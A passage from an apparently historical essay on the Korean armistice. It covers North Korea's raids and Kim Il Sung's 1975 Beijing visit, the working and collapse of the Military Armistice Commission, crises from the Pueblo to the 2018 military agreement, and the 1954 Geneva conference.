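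The raids failed to achieve their aims. The South caught or killed the infiltrators, and American military aid to South Korea reached 292 million dollars in 1968, more than the 183 million the South itself had spent on defence the year before. Five days after the plane went down, 24 American warships, including four aircraft carriers, appeared in the Sea of Japan. An American intelligence assessment found that the northern threat had strengthened support for South Korea's president, Park Chung Hee.

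Neither of Kim's allies backed him. The Soviet Union asked Washington for restraint and asked the North to forbid any action against American aircraft over international waters. China did not support the provocations, according to a memorandum from Kissinger to Nixon. Szalontai points out that Kim was most militant between January 1967 and May 1969, when North Korea's relations with China were at their worst. During the clashes of late 1967, the North made a show of friendship towards the Chinese officers on the MAC. A Chinese diplomat in Pyongyang thought the North's leaders wanted people to believe China stood behind them.

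In June 1970 the North proposed a non-aggression treaty and a federation of the two Koreas, on condition that American troops left. Shen and Lin think the North had to change its method because the raids had failed. Kim had not given up on revolution in the South. In November he told the Bulgarian ambassador that he would not negotiate with Park, and that he would give up force only if the opposition candidate, Kim Dae-jung, won the coming election.

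The United States had meanwhile decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 64,000 troops and give the South more military aid instead. The North did not invade after this cut of nearly a third. That fits the idea of a tripwire, which depends more on the presence of American soldiers than on their number. It also fits the possibility that the North had no plan to invade.

### Washington and Beijing agree to restrain their allies

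Kissinger and Zhou discussed Korea as soon as they opened secret talks in July 1971. Kissinger said that the South would not attack the North, but he worried that the North might attack the South. Zhou answered that the attackers should then be ready to suffer severe consequences. He also proposed that Washington and Beijing use their influence to keep their allies from military adventures. Nixon said much the same when he came to Beijing in February 1972. According to Shen and Lin, Washington and Beijing also reached an understanding to limit military aid to their Korean allies.

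China also changed its mind about the American garrison. It had long regarded the troops as a threat, and its first draft of the joint communiqué for Nixon's visit demanded their complete withdrawal from South Korea, but Chinese negotiators took that sentence out. Zhou still said that foreign troops should go, but he accepted a gradual withdrawal with no deadline, partly because he feared that Japanese forces might replace the Americans. In May 1974, according to a magazine report that Shen and Lin cite, Kim accused China of not opposing the American presence and of not wanting Korea to reunify.

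### Beijing, April 1975

Kim arrived in Beijing on 18 April 1975, the day after communist forces took Phnom Penh and twelve days before Saigon fell. Many historians believe he went to ask for help with a new war. According to the Wilson Center, the Cold War historian Bernd Schaefer told Voice of America that Kim sought Chinese help to reunify Korea by force, and that Chinese leaders dissuaded him because they did not want to endanger their new relationship with the United States. Chae (2012) takes a similar view in *East German Documents on Kim Il Sung’s April 1975 Trip to Beijing*, but writes that Kim "reportedly" made the request.

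At the welcoming banquet Kim said that if a revolution broke out in the South, the North would not stand idly by. If the enemy started a war, he said, the North would answer with war, and it would lose only the military demarcation line and gain reunification. Both threats were conditional, but Kim could decide for himself what counted as a revolution. Vice Premier Deng Xiaoping, who led the talks for China, spoke of peaceful reunification.

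East German diplomats worked out the rest from public texts. They noticed that the final communiqué gave only China's position on reunification, that Kim had stopped repeating his own, and that he sounded much more moderate by the end of the week. They inferred that the Chinese had refused to let him drag them into a war. This is a sensible way to read communist communiqués, but none of these diplomats attended the talks. According to Chae, a report from the East German embassy in Pyongyang two years later, in November 1977, stated that China had rejected a request to unify Korea through war. The embassy may simply have begun to state its earlier inference as fact.

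The Indian embassy in Beijing reached the same conclusion by other means. Its assessment survives in a Polish translation, UMD Digital Archive's *Record regarding Kim Il Sung's visit in Beijing* (1975). The Indian diplomats noted that Kim took only one Korean to his meeting with Mao, his army chief of staff, O Jin-u. They suspected that Kim wanted to brief Mao on the military situation and get his approval for an offensive. They wrote that the Chinese had clearly kept the North Koreans from an "adventurist course" while offering them more military, political and diplomatic support.

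The same report says that the Indian embassy in Pyongyang had learned that O Jin-u went to Beijing around 10 March and fixed the date of Kim's visit. If so, Kim arranged the trip in the month that the North Vietnamese offensive began, weeks before anyone could know how fast South Vietnam would collapse. Other evidence suggests that the visit was hurried. According to a South Korean cable published by the UMD Digital Archive, a foreign ministry official in another country said that Kim's request had come unexpectedly and had perplexed the Chinese, who were already hosting the Belgian prime minister.

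In June, Kim told Todor Zhivkov, the Bulgarian leader, that his policy of peaceful reunification had not changed and that his enemies had invented the plan to attack. A North Korean official had already told the East German ambassador that the visit was mostly a matter of protocol. These denials are weak evidence, because Kim would have said the same if China had just turned him down. The best evidence would be the minutes of Kim's conversation with Mao, which the Chinese archives had not released when Chae wrote.

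Kim probably raised the use of force in some form, because a chief of staff would be an unusual sole companion for a courtesy call. It is less certain that he asked for help with an invasion. He could instead have asked what China would do if South Koreans rose up against Park, and a cautious answer would have led to the same communiqué.

### Why China would have said no

The Indian embassy listed China's reasons for holding Kim back. The United States might respond very violently to repair the prestige it had lost in Indochina. A war could alarm Japan into rearming, and it would confirm the suspicions of the South-East Asian governments China was trying to win over. Kim might also lose, because South Korea had no guerrilla movement like South Vietnam's and the Indian diplomats thought its army larger and better equipped than the North's.

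The first and last of these reasons are deterrence, although it worked on Deng or Mao rather than Kim. If China refused because it feared an American response, the American threat prevented a war through its effect on Beijing. It is therefore misleading to treat restraint by patrons and deterrence as competing explanations with separate shares of the credit. China's other reasons, about Japan and South-East Asia, would have applied even if the Americans had been sure to stay out.

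The American response was also in doubt that spring. The Indian embassy thought the worst case for China was that Congress would again stop the administration from fighting and Japan would conclude that it had to arm itself. An American defeat may therefore make an ally's enemy bolder, or it may make that enemy's patron more nervous about what the Americans will do next. In December 1975 Deng told President Ford that China was not worried about the North attacking the South, and Ford replied that the United States would not tolerate military action in the region.

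### Telling the explanations apart

If patrons had been the main restraint on the North, the danger of an invasion should have grown as they lost influence. Shen and Lin argue that China's influence had already declined sharply by 1976, and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, but the North did not invade in either period. This counts against restraint by patrons as the whole explanation, but only weakly, because a patron that loses interest also stops supplying weapons and promising troops. The North would have been less likely to win a war even though it was freer to start one.

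The North's domestic priorities can explain some of Kim's caution in 1965. He told the Chinese delegation that his country was still in the middle of construction and did not want to stop. Industry had missed parts of its plan that year, and a drought had forced him to divert electricity to agriculture. But the CIA estimated that the North spent 15 to 20 per cent of its national output on defence in the late 1960s. South Korea spent about 4 per cent. A leader who put the economy first would not have spent so much on the military, though the war Kim was preparing for would also have destroyed what he was building.

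The South's growing strength helps explain why the North did not start a second war in later decades, but it cannot account for the 1950s and 1960s, when the South depended far more on American aid. Schaefer argues in *Overconfidence Shattered* that the early 1970s were the North's last best chance to unify Korea on its own terms. The Wilson Center's summary of an article by Sergey Radchenko and Schaefer describes how Kim tried to "democratize" and then "revolutionize" the South through dialogue, and failed because he misread southern politics and overestimated the North's appeal. Park emerged from the talks with a firmer grip on power. Once a revolution in the South had become unlikely, the North could unify Korea only by beating a southern army that was getting stronger.

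The absence of a second war does not by itself show that deterrence was strong, because chance could also explain it. If the chance of a second war had been 1 per cent each year after the 1953 armistice, there would still have been about an even chance of reaching 2026 without one. The raids of the late 1960s and the downing of the American plane could each have led to a much larger conflict if one president or general had chosen differently.

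Chinese and North Korean records would help separate these explanations. If the minutes of April 1975 showed Kim proposing an invasion and Mao refusing, China would deserve direct credit for preventing a war that year. If they showed Kim asking only about a southern uprising, the decision not to invade had probably been made in Pyongyang. Records of the Chinese leaders' discussions could show whether they opposed a war because they feared the Americans or for other reasons. Northern war plans would be the most useful. If planners assumed that large American reinforcements would arrive and concluded that the North would lose, that would be the clearest sign that the alliance deterred an invasion. Plans that hardly mentioned the Americans would suggest that the garrison mattered less than its supporters think.

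On the evidence so far, the strongest case for deterrence is indirect. Kim was interested in using force and tried it on a smaller scale, but he never launched a large war that would have meant fighting the American army directly. The timing of his restraint does not match changes in the number of American troops. It fits better with a leader who wanted an ally to join him or a revolution in South Korea before he took on the United States, and had neither.

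### From tunnels to missiles

When Kim ruled out a northern atomic bomb in 1965, American weapons that could fire nuclear warheads had been in the South for seven years. The North tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. According to Wilson Quarterly (2020), the North later tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and American intelligence concluded that it could make a warhead small enough to fit on one. The magazine judged that the North was close to being able to strike the American mainland.

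These weapons address a fear that Kim described to the Chinese in 1965, that nobody could know when the Americans might attack again. The ability to threaten an American city protects a government against invasion better than tunnels do, and the government does not need a patron's permission to use it. This is deterrence by punishment, directed at the United States and South Korea.

The same weapons make the American promise to defend the South less credible. The tripwire was built for a war in which the United States might lose its soldiers in Korea. A president who might also lose a city at home has more reason to hesitate, and a northern leader may expect that hesitation. This lowers q, the chance in the earlier calculation that the Americans fight, and so makes an attack more tempting. South Korea's strength makes an attack less tempting, because a North that would probably lose to the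 South alone gains little from keeping the Americans out.

Nobody can say with confidence which effect is larger, since both depend on what a few people in Pyongyang believe. The consequences of a mistake are easier to compare. In the 1960s a failure of deterrence could have led to a war something like that of 1950 to 1953, with the added danger of American nuclear weapons. Now both sides could use nuclear weapons, and leaders who expected to lose would have reason to fire early, before the other side destroyed their missiles. This makes a misread troop movement or a clash over a missing marker more dangerous, because there may be much less time to find out what happened.

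## Handling violations and crises

The Military Armistice Commission (MAC), made up of five officers from each side, was responsible for investigating clashes. It held 459 full meetings between 1953 and 1991. It rarely settled who had broken the armistice, but it gave the two armies a place to talk in several crises that could have led to war. Since it stopped meeting, generals and presidents have had to find other ways to keep clashes small.

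### How the commission was meant to work

When someone reported a violation in the DMZ, such as shots across the line, the senior officer of either side on the MAC could send out a joint observer team. Under the rules in the *Index to Agreements Subsequent to the Signing of the Armistice Agreement*, each side supplied two or three officers ranked major or above, and both had an equal chance to collect facts and hear witnesses. The two halves of the team then worked out which facts they agreed on, and each wrote its own report giving those facts and its view of the rest.

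The reports went to the MAC. If it found a violation, it had to tell the commanders of both sides immediately, and paragraph 13(e) of the armistice required each commander to punish his own offenders. But each side held half the seats on the MAC, so it could find a violation only if the accused side agreed.

Colonels serving as secretaries handled smaller matters. Duty officers from both sides passed messages every day and kept telephones at Panmunjom. This left the full commission with less to do, and in January 1954 the two sides agreed that it would meet only when one of them asked.

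The number of observer teams also fell, from ten to six in March 1954 and to five in July 1955. In *The Frontlines of Freedom*, a study of a 1967 clash, Hahn (2022) argues that these cuts weakened the MAC's ability to investigate just as both sides were putting soldiers in the DMZ as "police", which made clashes more likely. More teams might have reached the scene faster and settled more of the facts, but they would still have sent two reports to a commission that could not choose between them.

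In April 1967, five North Korean soldiers who had crossed the Military Demarcation Line died in a clash below Guard Post Ouellette, an American-run position about 50 metres from the line. An observer team met at a nearby marker on 7 April and the Military Armistice Commission met the next day, so the procedure could work quickly. But Hahn concludes that both sides generally used such meetings to censure each other, which raised tension further.

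### A million accusations

According to *Peace-keeping in the Korean Peninsula* (Jonsson, 2009), North Korea's side called 340 of the 459 meetings. It used many of them to protest against American weapons and exercises. At the last meeting, on 13 February 1991, it demanded a halt to Team Spirit, an annual American and South Korean exercise. The senior officer on the southern side replied that he had invited the North to observe it.

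Each side also sent the other monthly statistics on violations. From 1953 to April 1994 the UN Command accused the North of 425,271 violations, and the North accused the Command of 835,573. These are among the longest records of incidents on the peninsula, but they are poor evidence of how dangerous the peninsula was. The table gives Jonsson's figures for selected years. Its third column counts police in the DMZ who were not wearing their identifying armbands, and its fourth combines armed attacks, shootings and intrusions by spies.

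| Year | Command's charges against the North | Missing armbands | Attacks, shootings and spies | North's charges against the Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 495 | 459 | 6 | 6,744 |
| 1966 | 711 | 635 | 33 | 8,289 |
| 1967 | 491 | 212 | 191 | 7,657 |
| 1968 | 780 | 50 | 572 | 9,087 |
| 1969 | 522 | 30 | 140 | 8,464 |
| 1976 | 8,866 | 7,065 | 6 | 30,105 |
| 1987 | 105,231 | 92,293 | 47 | 101,346 |

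The Command's total for 1987 was 135 times its total for 1968, the year northern commandos tried to kill the South Korean president, but most of the 1987 charges were about armbands. The total fell from 1966 to 1967, although attacks, shootings and spying rose almost sixfold. The fourth column follows the violence much better, but it contains only six charges for 1976, the year of the killings at Panmunjom, because each incident counts once, however serious.

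The figures are also counts of accusations, and the two sides admitted almost none of them. In the tables Jonsson prints, the Command admitted 95 violations, mostly by aircraft that had strayed north, and the North admitted 12, ten of them by spies. Jonsson notes that other counts of these admissions differ.

Counts that leave out minor breaches are far lower. One tally lists 221 North Korean violations up to January 2011, including 26 military attacks. The trend after 1994 is no more reliable, because the exchange of statistics had ended. Jonsson cites another scholar's figures, in which claimed violations by the North fell from 8,726 in 1992 to 811 in 1996. Yet in April 1996 several hundred armed northern soldiers entered the Joint Security Area (JSA), the small area at Panmunjom where the two sides meet. That September a northern submarine ran aground in the South, which led to a 49-day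 hunt for its crew.

The commission was more useful for matters that both sides wanted to settle, such as returning people. In December 1979, for example, an American patrol near Guard Post Ouellette got lost in fog and walked into a northern minefield. One soldier died, and the Americans got his body back five days later.

### The fighting of 1966 to 1969 and the Pueblo

The raids of the late 1960s killed several hundred soldiers. One count for October 1966 to October 1969 gives 299 South Koreans, 397 North Koreans and 75 Americans. *The Korean Armistice's Iffy Anniversary* (Bay, 2023), an opinion column, gives the same figure for South Koreans but only 43 Americans. The other 32 are probably the 31 men on the reconnaissance plane that the North shot down in 1969 and one sailor killed on the *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship.

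North Korean patrol boats seized the *Pueblo* on 23 January 1968, two days after the commandos reached Seoul. President Park wanted to retaliate for the raid. President Johnson sent warships and aircraft to the region, called up reservists, and considered a blockade and air strikes. But an attack would probably have led to the crew's deaths, and a week after the seizure the communist forces in Vietnam launched their Tet offensive. Johnson chose to negotiate. He sent an envoy, Cyrus Vance, to Seoul to calm Park and promise 100 million dollars in extra military aid.

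The MAC's senior officers from the two sides then met privately at Panmunjom nearly thirty times. On 23 December the American officer, Major General Gilbert Woodward, signed a confession and apology that the North had written, after saying aloud that it was false. The North released the 82 surviving crewmen across a bridge at Panmunjom the same day. The North published the signed paper and the Americans published Woodward's statement, so each government could tell its own people that it had not given way.

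### The killings at Panmunjom, August 1976

Until 1976, guards from both sides could walk anywhere in the JSA, and the North had guard posts in the southern half. Scuffles were common. Jonsson's tables show that the UN Command proposed talks about security there three times in 1970 and complained about broken rules in the JSA ten times at full meetings between 1970 and 1975.

A poplar tree blocked the view between two of the Command's posts near the bridge. On 6 August northern soldiers turned away a party sent to cut it down. On 18 August the Command sent five Korean workers to trim it, with an escort led by two American officers, Captain Arthur Bonifas and First Lieutenant Mark Barrett. A North Korean officer told them to stop, and when Bonifas refused, the officer called for more men. They attacked with clubs and with axes the workers had dropped, and no one fired a shot. Within a few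 minutes they had killed Bonifas and Barrett and wounded four other Americans and five South Koreans.

The North said the Americans had come to cut the tree without its consent and had attacked guards who tried to dissuade them. The Command's film of part of the fight contradicted this account. It is still unclear whether anyone in Pyongyang ordered the killings. The guards had called for reinforcements, which suggests some planning, but they killed with tools they picked up on the spot.

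Secretary of State Henry Kissinger wanted to punish the North, and officials discussed shelling a northern barracks near the JSA. President Ford rejected an attack, later explaining that too strong a response might have grown into a full-scale war. He instead approved a plan by General Richard Stilwell, the UN commander, to go back and cut down the tree with enough force behind the workers to deter interference.

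The Command raised its alert level and brought in more aircraft, and the aircraft carrier *Midway* sailed for Korean waters. At seven in the morning on 21 August, engineers with chainsaws drove into the JSA, guarded by American soldiers and South Korean special forces. The guards were supposed to carry only pistols and clubs. Attack helicopters and helicopters carrying infantry circled nearby, and B-52 bombers flew within range of North Korean radar. Between 150 and 200 North Korean soldiers arrived with automatic weapons and watched. The engineers felled the tree in about forty minutes and left the stump.

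The Command had artillery ready to respond, so a northern soldier who opened fire could have started a larger battle. The plan made shooting less likely in several ways. The tree stood on the southern side, so removing it took nothing from the North, and the work was over before Pyongyang had much time to decide anything. North Korea could see from the bombers that a fight would bring heavy losses, and from the men with chainsaws that the Americans did not want one.

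Within hours the North's senior officer on the MAC asked for a private meeting and delivered a message from Kim Il Sung to Stilwell. Kim called the incident "regretful" and said both sides should try to prevent another. He did not accept blame, and he urged the Command to avoid provocations. The State Department called the message unacceptable, then a day later called it a positive step.

At a MAC meeting on 25 August the North proposed keeping the guards apart, much as the Command had wanted in 1970. The secretaries signed the change on 6 September. Soldiers in the JSA now had to stay on their own side of the line, except for up to fifteen MAC officers and assistants at a time. The North removed its posts from the southern half. The two sides marked the line between the conference huts with a concrete strip 50 centimetres wide and 5 centimetres high, and elsewhere with posts ten metres apart.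 Because a blocked view had started the confrontation, they also promised not to put up anything that blocked the other side's view.

The Command made no complaint about broken JSA rules at a full meeting for the rest of the 1970s. The new arrangement did not end all violence. In November 1984 a Soviet visitor ran across the line to defect, and three North Korean soldiers and one South Korean died in the gunfight that followed. But the arrangement reduced the contact that had led to fights, and it did not require deciding who was to blame for the earlier deaths.

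### The commission stops working, 1991 to 1994

On 25 March 1991 the UN commander, General Robert RisCassi, appointed a South Korean, Major General Hwang Won-tak, as his side's senior officer on the Military Armistice Commission. Two days later the North declared that it could not meet with him or exchange messages he had signed. According to U.S. Forces Korea, South Korean officers have held the post ever since his appointment.

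The North had often objected that South Korea was not a party to the armistice, and it wanted a peace treaty with the United States. If a South Korean general spoke for the Command, the North would find it harder to present the armistice as a matter between Pyongyang and Washington. The Command answered that paragraph 20 of the armistice let its commander choose his officers and did not specify their nationality. The text supports the Command, but the appointment predictably gave the North a reason to leave a body that could work only with its consent. Washington and Seoul gained a clearer South Korean role in keeping the armistice but lost the main formal meeting.

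The next serious clash showed the effect of this loss. On 21 and 22 May 1992 South Korean soldiers killed three northern soldiers about a kilometre south of the line. The dead men wore poor copies of South Korean uniforms and carried American-type rifles, grenades and cameras. The Command investigated alone and concluded that the infiltration was deliberate. According to Jonsson, it asked the North seven times to attend a meeting. UPI (1992) reported that Hwang waited at Panmunjom on 29 May for his northern counterpart, who stayed away without notice. The North later told the UN Security Council that the South had staged the incident to hold back talks between the two Koreas.

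Colonels from the two sides continued to meet, and the direct telephone stayed open. That same month, the North returned the remains of thirty American soldiers through the Command. Jonsson lists further returns in 1993 and cites an explanation that the North hoped the returns would help it win a treaty with the United States.

In April 1994 the North withdrew from the MAC altogether, and in May it set up its own military mission at Panmunjom. China recalled its officers later that year. The Command has kept its half of the MAC, which investigates and reports on incidents without the North.

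In June 1998 the Command and the northern army agreed to hold talks between generals as a substitute. The rules, also in the *Index*, avoided the quarrel over Hwang's post. Each side could choose up to four delegates, all with an equal voice, so a South Korean could take part while an American led the delegation. Either side could ask for a meeting. The talks had no power to make findings, but they gave the two armies a way to communicate after a clash. The first took place that month, just after a northern submarine was caught in a fishing net off the South's coast. Later rounds often achieved little. Jonsson records two meetings in March 2009 on easing border tension, one that produced no tangible results and another whose agenda was kept secret.

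Telephone lines have been no more dependable. The North cut the last remaining phone and fax link with the South in March 2009, during an American and South Korean exercise, and restored it twelve days later. In 2013 it cut its line to the Command at Panmunjom. Until that line reopened in 2018, the Command's officers read messages across the border through a megaphone. The North tends to cut these lines when relations are bad and the two armies need them most.

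### Crises without the commission

**The nuclear crisis of 1994.** In spring 1994 the North removed spent fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon, and inspectors could no longer work out how much plutonium it had produced for weapons. Washington prepared sanctions, which the North said would mean war, and the Pentagon examined a strike on the site. Don Oberdorfer reports in *The Two Koreas* that the American military estimated a war would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first ninety days.

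On 16 June President Clinton was meeting his advisers to choose a plan for sending more troops. They worried that the North might attack first if it saw the reinforcements coming, and the American embassy in Seoul was preparing to evacuate civilians. During the meeting former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that Kim Il Sung would freeze the programme, which allowed negotiations to resume. Carter was a private citizen, and some of Clinton's officials resented his trip, but he gave Kim a way to back down.

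In December that year an American helicopter strayed about ten kilometres into the North, which shot it down, killing one of its two pilots. With the MAC no longer working, Washington sent a diplomat to Pyongyang, and the North freed the survivor after 13 days. In similar cases while the MAC still worked, the North had released a captured airman within days in 1977 but held two helicopter pilots for a year from 1963. How long it held prisoners probably depended more on its interests at the time than on the channel used for talks.

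**The sea clashes, 1999 to 2010.** In December 1973, the North challenged the Northern Limit Line at the Military Armistice Commission and implied that ships sailing to the southern-held islands would need its permission, according to the Wilson Center's *Origins of the Northern Limit Line*. Fishing made the dispute worse, because crab boats from both sides work the same waters in June. On 15 June 1999, after southern ships had rammed northern boats for days to push them back, the two navies exchanged fire. The South sank a torpedo boat and killed northern sailors, though the number is disputed. Three years later the North opened fire on a southern patrol boat, and six South Koreans died.

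Both battles ended quickly. The two navies agreed in 2004 to use a common radio frequency, but this did not prevent another exchange of fire in November 2009. On 26 March 2010 an explosion sank the *Cheonan*, killing 46 sailors. International investigators led by South Korea blamed a North Korean torpedo. President Lee Myung-bak cut off most trade with the North but did not strike back, partly because the investigation took nearly two months.

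On 23 November 2010, North Korea shelled Yeonpyeong island after a South Korean artillery exercise, killing two marines and two civilians. Marines there fired back within about 15 minutes, and South Korean fighters were in the air. Robert Gates, then the US defence secretary, writes in his memoir *Duty* (2014) that he and his colleagues thought Seoul's original plans for retaliation, which involved aircraft as well as artillery, were disproportionate. He, President Obama, the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs telephoned their South Korean counterparts over several days. Gates also saw signs that China was pressing the North to calm down.

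Gates credits these calls with keeping the South from doing more than shelling the northern batteries. But the marines had already fired back on the afternoon of the attack, so the calls can only have affected what Seoul did next. They still mattered, because an air strike on a northern base would have forced Kim Jong Il to escalate or accept humiliation. On 20 December the South held another firing exercise on the island, and the North did nothing, though it had threatened to retaliate. Seoul then loosened its rules so that local commanders could return fire without waiting for permission.

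In August 2015, two South Korean soldiers lost limbs to mines in the DMZ, where three were wounded in a similar way in September 2026. Seoul blamed the North and switched on loudspeakers that broadcast propaganda across the line. The two sides exchanged artillery fire, then senior officials negotiated at Panmunjom for more than two days. The North expressed regret that the soldiers had been hurt, without admitting that it had laid the mines, and the South turned the loudspeakers off.

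In 2017 North Korea tested its first intercontinental missiles and its most powerful nuclear device. In August President Trump threatened it with "fire and fury", and the North Korean army said it was studying a plan to fire missiles into the sea near Guam. In September American bombers flew up North Korea's east coast, and North Korea's foreign minister claimed the right to shoot them down even outside its airspace.

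Some officials in Washington were considering a limited strike to show resolve. The North could easily have mistaken one for the start of an invasion, since it had no way to know whether more bombers were following. The crisis eased when Kim Jong Un offered to take part in the Winter Olympics in South Korea, and the allies postponed their spring exercises. On 3 January 2018 the North answered the phone line between the two Koreas at Panmunjom for the first time in almost two years.

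That autumn, on 13 November, a northern soldier ran through the JSA to the South while his comrades shot at him, and one of them briefly crossed the line. Southern guards did not return fire. The UN Command found that the North had broken the armistice twice, by shooting across the line and by crossing it, and published the finding with video from its cameras.

### Danger from one's own side

South Korea has also put the armistice at risk, beginning with Rhee's attempts to block it. In 1964 and 1967 South Korean agents crossed the DMZ to kill northern soldiers, and raids in 1967 sabotaged about fifty northern facilities. In 1976 William Clements, the US deputy defence secretary, told Kissinger that there had been some 200 raids or incursions into the North from the South, none by American forces. Some of the South Korean special forces at the tree-cutting that August are said to have brought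 hidden rifles and grenade launchers, against orders, so the Americans would not have known how heavily armed their own side was if a fight had started.

The UN Command has sometimes publicly found the South in violation of the armistice. In May 2020 northern troops fired four rounds at a southern guard post, and southern troops fired about thirty in return. The Command said that both sides had violated the armistice and that it could not establish whether the first shots were deliberate, because the North had not supplied information. In December 2022 five northern drones entered southern airspace, Seoul sent drones north in reply, and the Command again found violations by both sides. These findings carry less weight than joint ones, but they make it harder for the North to dismiss the Command as a mouthpiece for Seoul.

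The most serious recent case also involved drones. In October 2024 North Korea said that South Korean drones had dropped leaflets over Pyongyang on three nights. It put artillery units near the border on alert and warned that it would respond to another flight. South Korea's military said it could not confirm the claim. On 3 December President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Parliament overturned it within hours, and he later lost his office.

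In November 2025 a special prosecutor indicted Yoon, his defence minister Kim Yong-hyun and Yeo In-hyung, the former military counterintelligence chief, for benefiting the enemy and abuse of power. The prosecutor alleged that they had sent the drones to provoke the North and create a pretext for martial law. The evidence included notes on Yeo's phone about creating an unstable situation and choosing targets that would make the North lose face. The defendants denied the charges, and their side described the flights as a legitimate response to the thousands of balloons carrying rubbish that the North had been sending over the border since May 2024. The Seoul Central District Court took up the drone case separately from Yoon's insurrection trial.

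The balloons gave the military a reason to respond, so the flights alone prove little about motive. The notes are stronger evidence because they discuss a northern reaction as something to bring about. For the armistice, the motive matters less than the secrecy. The North was complaining about a real breach that the South did not publicly acknowledge, and no joint team remained to investigate. If the North had fired on a drone base, most South Koreans and probably many of their allies would have thought the attack was unprovoked.

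### The military agreement of 2018

The most ambitious attempt to prevent clashes since 1953 came during the summits of 2018. On 19 September the two defence ministers signed the Comprehensive Military Agreement in Pyongyang. It dealt with the activities that had led to earlier fights:

- neither army would fire artillery or hold field exercises of regiment size or larger within five kilometres of the line;
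- aircraft would stay away from the line, by 20 kilometres in the west and 40 in the east for planes, and by shorter distances for helicopters and drones;
- in stretches of sea off both coasts, neither side would hold firing exercises, and coastal guns would have their barrels covered and their ports closed;
- on land and at sea, soldiers would broadcast two warnings and fire two sets of warning shots before using force;
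- each side would remove eleven guard posts in the DMZ as a first step;
- the two Koreas and the UN Command would disarm the JSA.

Much of this happened within months. The two armies took down the guard posts, keeping one building each as a relic, and in October the guards in the JSA put away their weapons. Each side also cut its guards there to 35, the limit the MAC had set in 1953. But a joint military committee that was supposed to discuss exercises, arms build-ups and disputes never met. The agreement had detailed rules but, like the armistice after 1991, no working body to deal with complaints.

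South Korea's defence ministry counted 17 clear breaches by the end of 2022, 15 of them in the last three months of that year. Another military count is about 3,600, but some 3,400 of those were occasions when a coastal gun port was open. Open ports, like the armbands, are a poor guide to the risk of a clash. The ministry's count shows more clearly that the agreement began to fail late in 2022, when northern artillery fired repeatedly into the sea zones.

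South Korean critics objected most to the flight ban. The South relied on aircraft and drones to watch the northern artillery aimed at Seoul, while the North had little aerial surveillance to give up. Supporters answered that satellites and long-range sensors could replace much of that surveillance, and that the agreement had kept patrols and gunners apart. No soldier died in a border clash between the two Koreas while both sides followed most of the rules. But that period also began with friendly summits, so it is hard to say how much of the calm came from the rules.

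On 21 November 2023 the North launched a military reconnaissance satellite. The next day Seoul suspended the flight ban, and a day later the North said it would no longer be bound by any of the agreement. It sent soldiers back to the sites of its demolished guard posts and gave pistols to its guards in the JSA, and the Command rearmed its own guards there. In January 2024 northern artillery fired into the sea zone near Yeonpyeong, and southern marines replied with a firing exercise. After the first rubbish balloons arrived, Seoul suspended the whole agreement on 4 June 2024 and soon resumed artillery exercises near the line.

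Seoul has since tried to rebuild some of these safeguards. In August 2025 President Lee Jae Myung said he would restore the agreement in stages. That December his deputy national security adviser visited the DMZ and discussed with the Command's side of the MAC how to prevent accidental clashes, according to *UNC Hosts ROK National Security Office Deputy Director for DMZ Visit* (2025), a notice from DVIDS, the US military's media service. The North has not answered the South's calls on the military phone lines since April 2023, but its officers still take calls from the UN Command at Panmunjom.

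## Trying to turn the halt into a settlement

The two Koreas meant their 2018 military agreement to make the armistice safer. To replace the armistice, governments would have to agree on the questions the generals left out in 1953. They have made several serious attempts since 1954, and most stalled on the same few disputes.

### Geneva, 1954

The political conference that the generals had recommended in paragraph 60 opened in Geneva on 26 April 1954. The Asan Forum's *The 1954 Geneva Conference on Korea*, which draws on American, Chinese and Russian documents, reports that the two sides struggled even to agree on how to meet. The United States recognised neither the Chinese nor the North Korean government, and both refused to meet under the United Nations, which they regarded as an enemy in the war. So the United States invited South Korea and the countries that had fought beside it, and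 the Soviet Union invited China and North Korea. The Americans threatened to attend only as observers if the seating gave China equal status with them. The British and Soviet foreign ministers settled the matter a day before the opening.

Dulles brought three plans, and his officials would have accepted any of them. He would first propose that the North join the existing southern state. If the other side refused, he would suggest elections in both halves under the southern constitution. The third plan, held in reserve, was to elect an assembly that would write a new constitution.

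Nam Il, by then North Korea's foreign minister, wanted foreign troops to leave and a commission with equal numbers of members from North and South to organise elections. The South had more than twice as many people, so equal membership would have given the North a veto that it could not have won in an election.

Both sides then made concessions. In May Pyun Yung-tai, the South Korean foreign minister, dropped his government's claim that only the North needed to vote and offered a fourteen-point plan for elections throughout Korea. He told his allies that the vote must be held under South Korea's constitution and that Chinese troops must leave first, according to a telegram published by the U.S. State Department. According to China's Foreign Ministry, he wanted them out a month before the election. The Asan Forum describes the plan as requiring all foreign troops to leave before the vote,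 but a State Department telegram on the allies' speeches mentions only the Chinese.

In June Zhou Enlai accepted that seats in a new parliament should be proportional to population. He also proposed that the NNSC's neutral inspectors oversee the elections, according to a newspaper report of the time, *New China Sees “No Need For Despair” Over Korea* (Papers Past).

By then the main dispute was over who would supervise the vote. The sixteen governments on the southern side insisted on the United Nations, which the communist side regarded as a party to the war. The sixteen found Zhou's alternative just as unacceptable, having watched the NNSC split evenly for ten months.

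USIP attributes the collapse of the conference to the communist side's refusal of UN supervision. That was the main disagreement, but the American delegation chose when to end the talks, because it feared that the communist side would now concede everything else and look reasonable. Some of its allies wanted to continue. On 15 June, the last day, Zhou proposed a closing statement that committed everyone to keep working for a "united, independent and democratic Korea". The allies had used the same phrase in their *Joint Policy Declaration Concerning the Korean Armistice* (1953, Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library). The Americans were furious that China might have the last word, and the chairman, Anthony Eden, closed the conference without a statement.

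A few more weeks of talks might have produced an agreed text, but probably not an election. Before the conference, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had heard that Kim Il Sung did not welcome free elections. Rhee had not approved Pyun's plan in advance, although he later said he would have honoured it. An all-Korean vote would have put one of the two governments out of office while it still had an army, and no supervisor could have made that government accept the result.

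Washington and Beijing had each drafted smaller steps, such as trade between North and South Korea, in case the talks failed, but neither presented them in Geneva. In November 1954 fifteen of the governments told the UN General Assembly that Geneva should count as the conference recommended in paragraph 60, and that its failure left the armistice in force. After the Assembly approved their report, by 50 votes to 5 with four abstentions according to the State Department, nobody was obliged to try again.

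### Two agreements between the Koreas, 1972 and 1991

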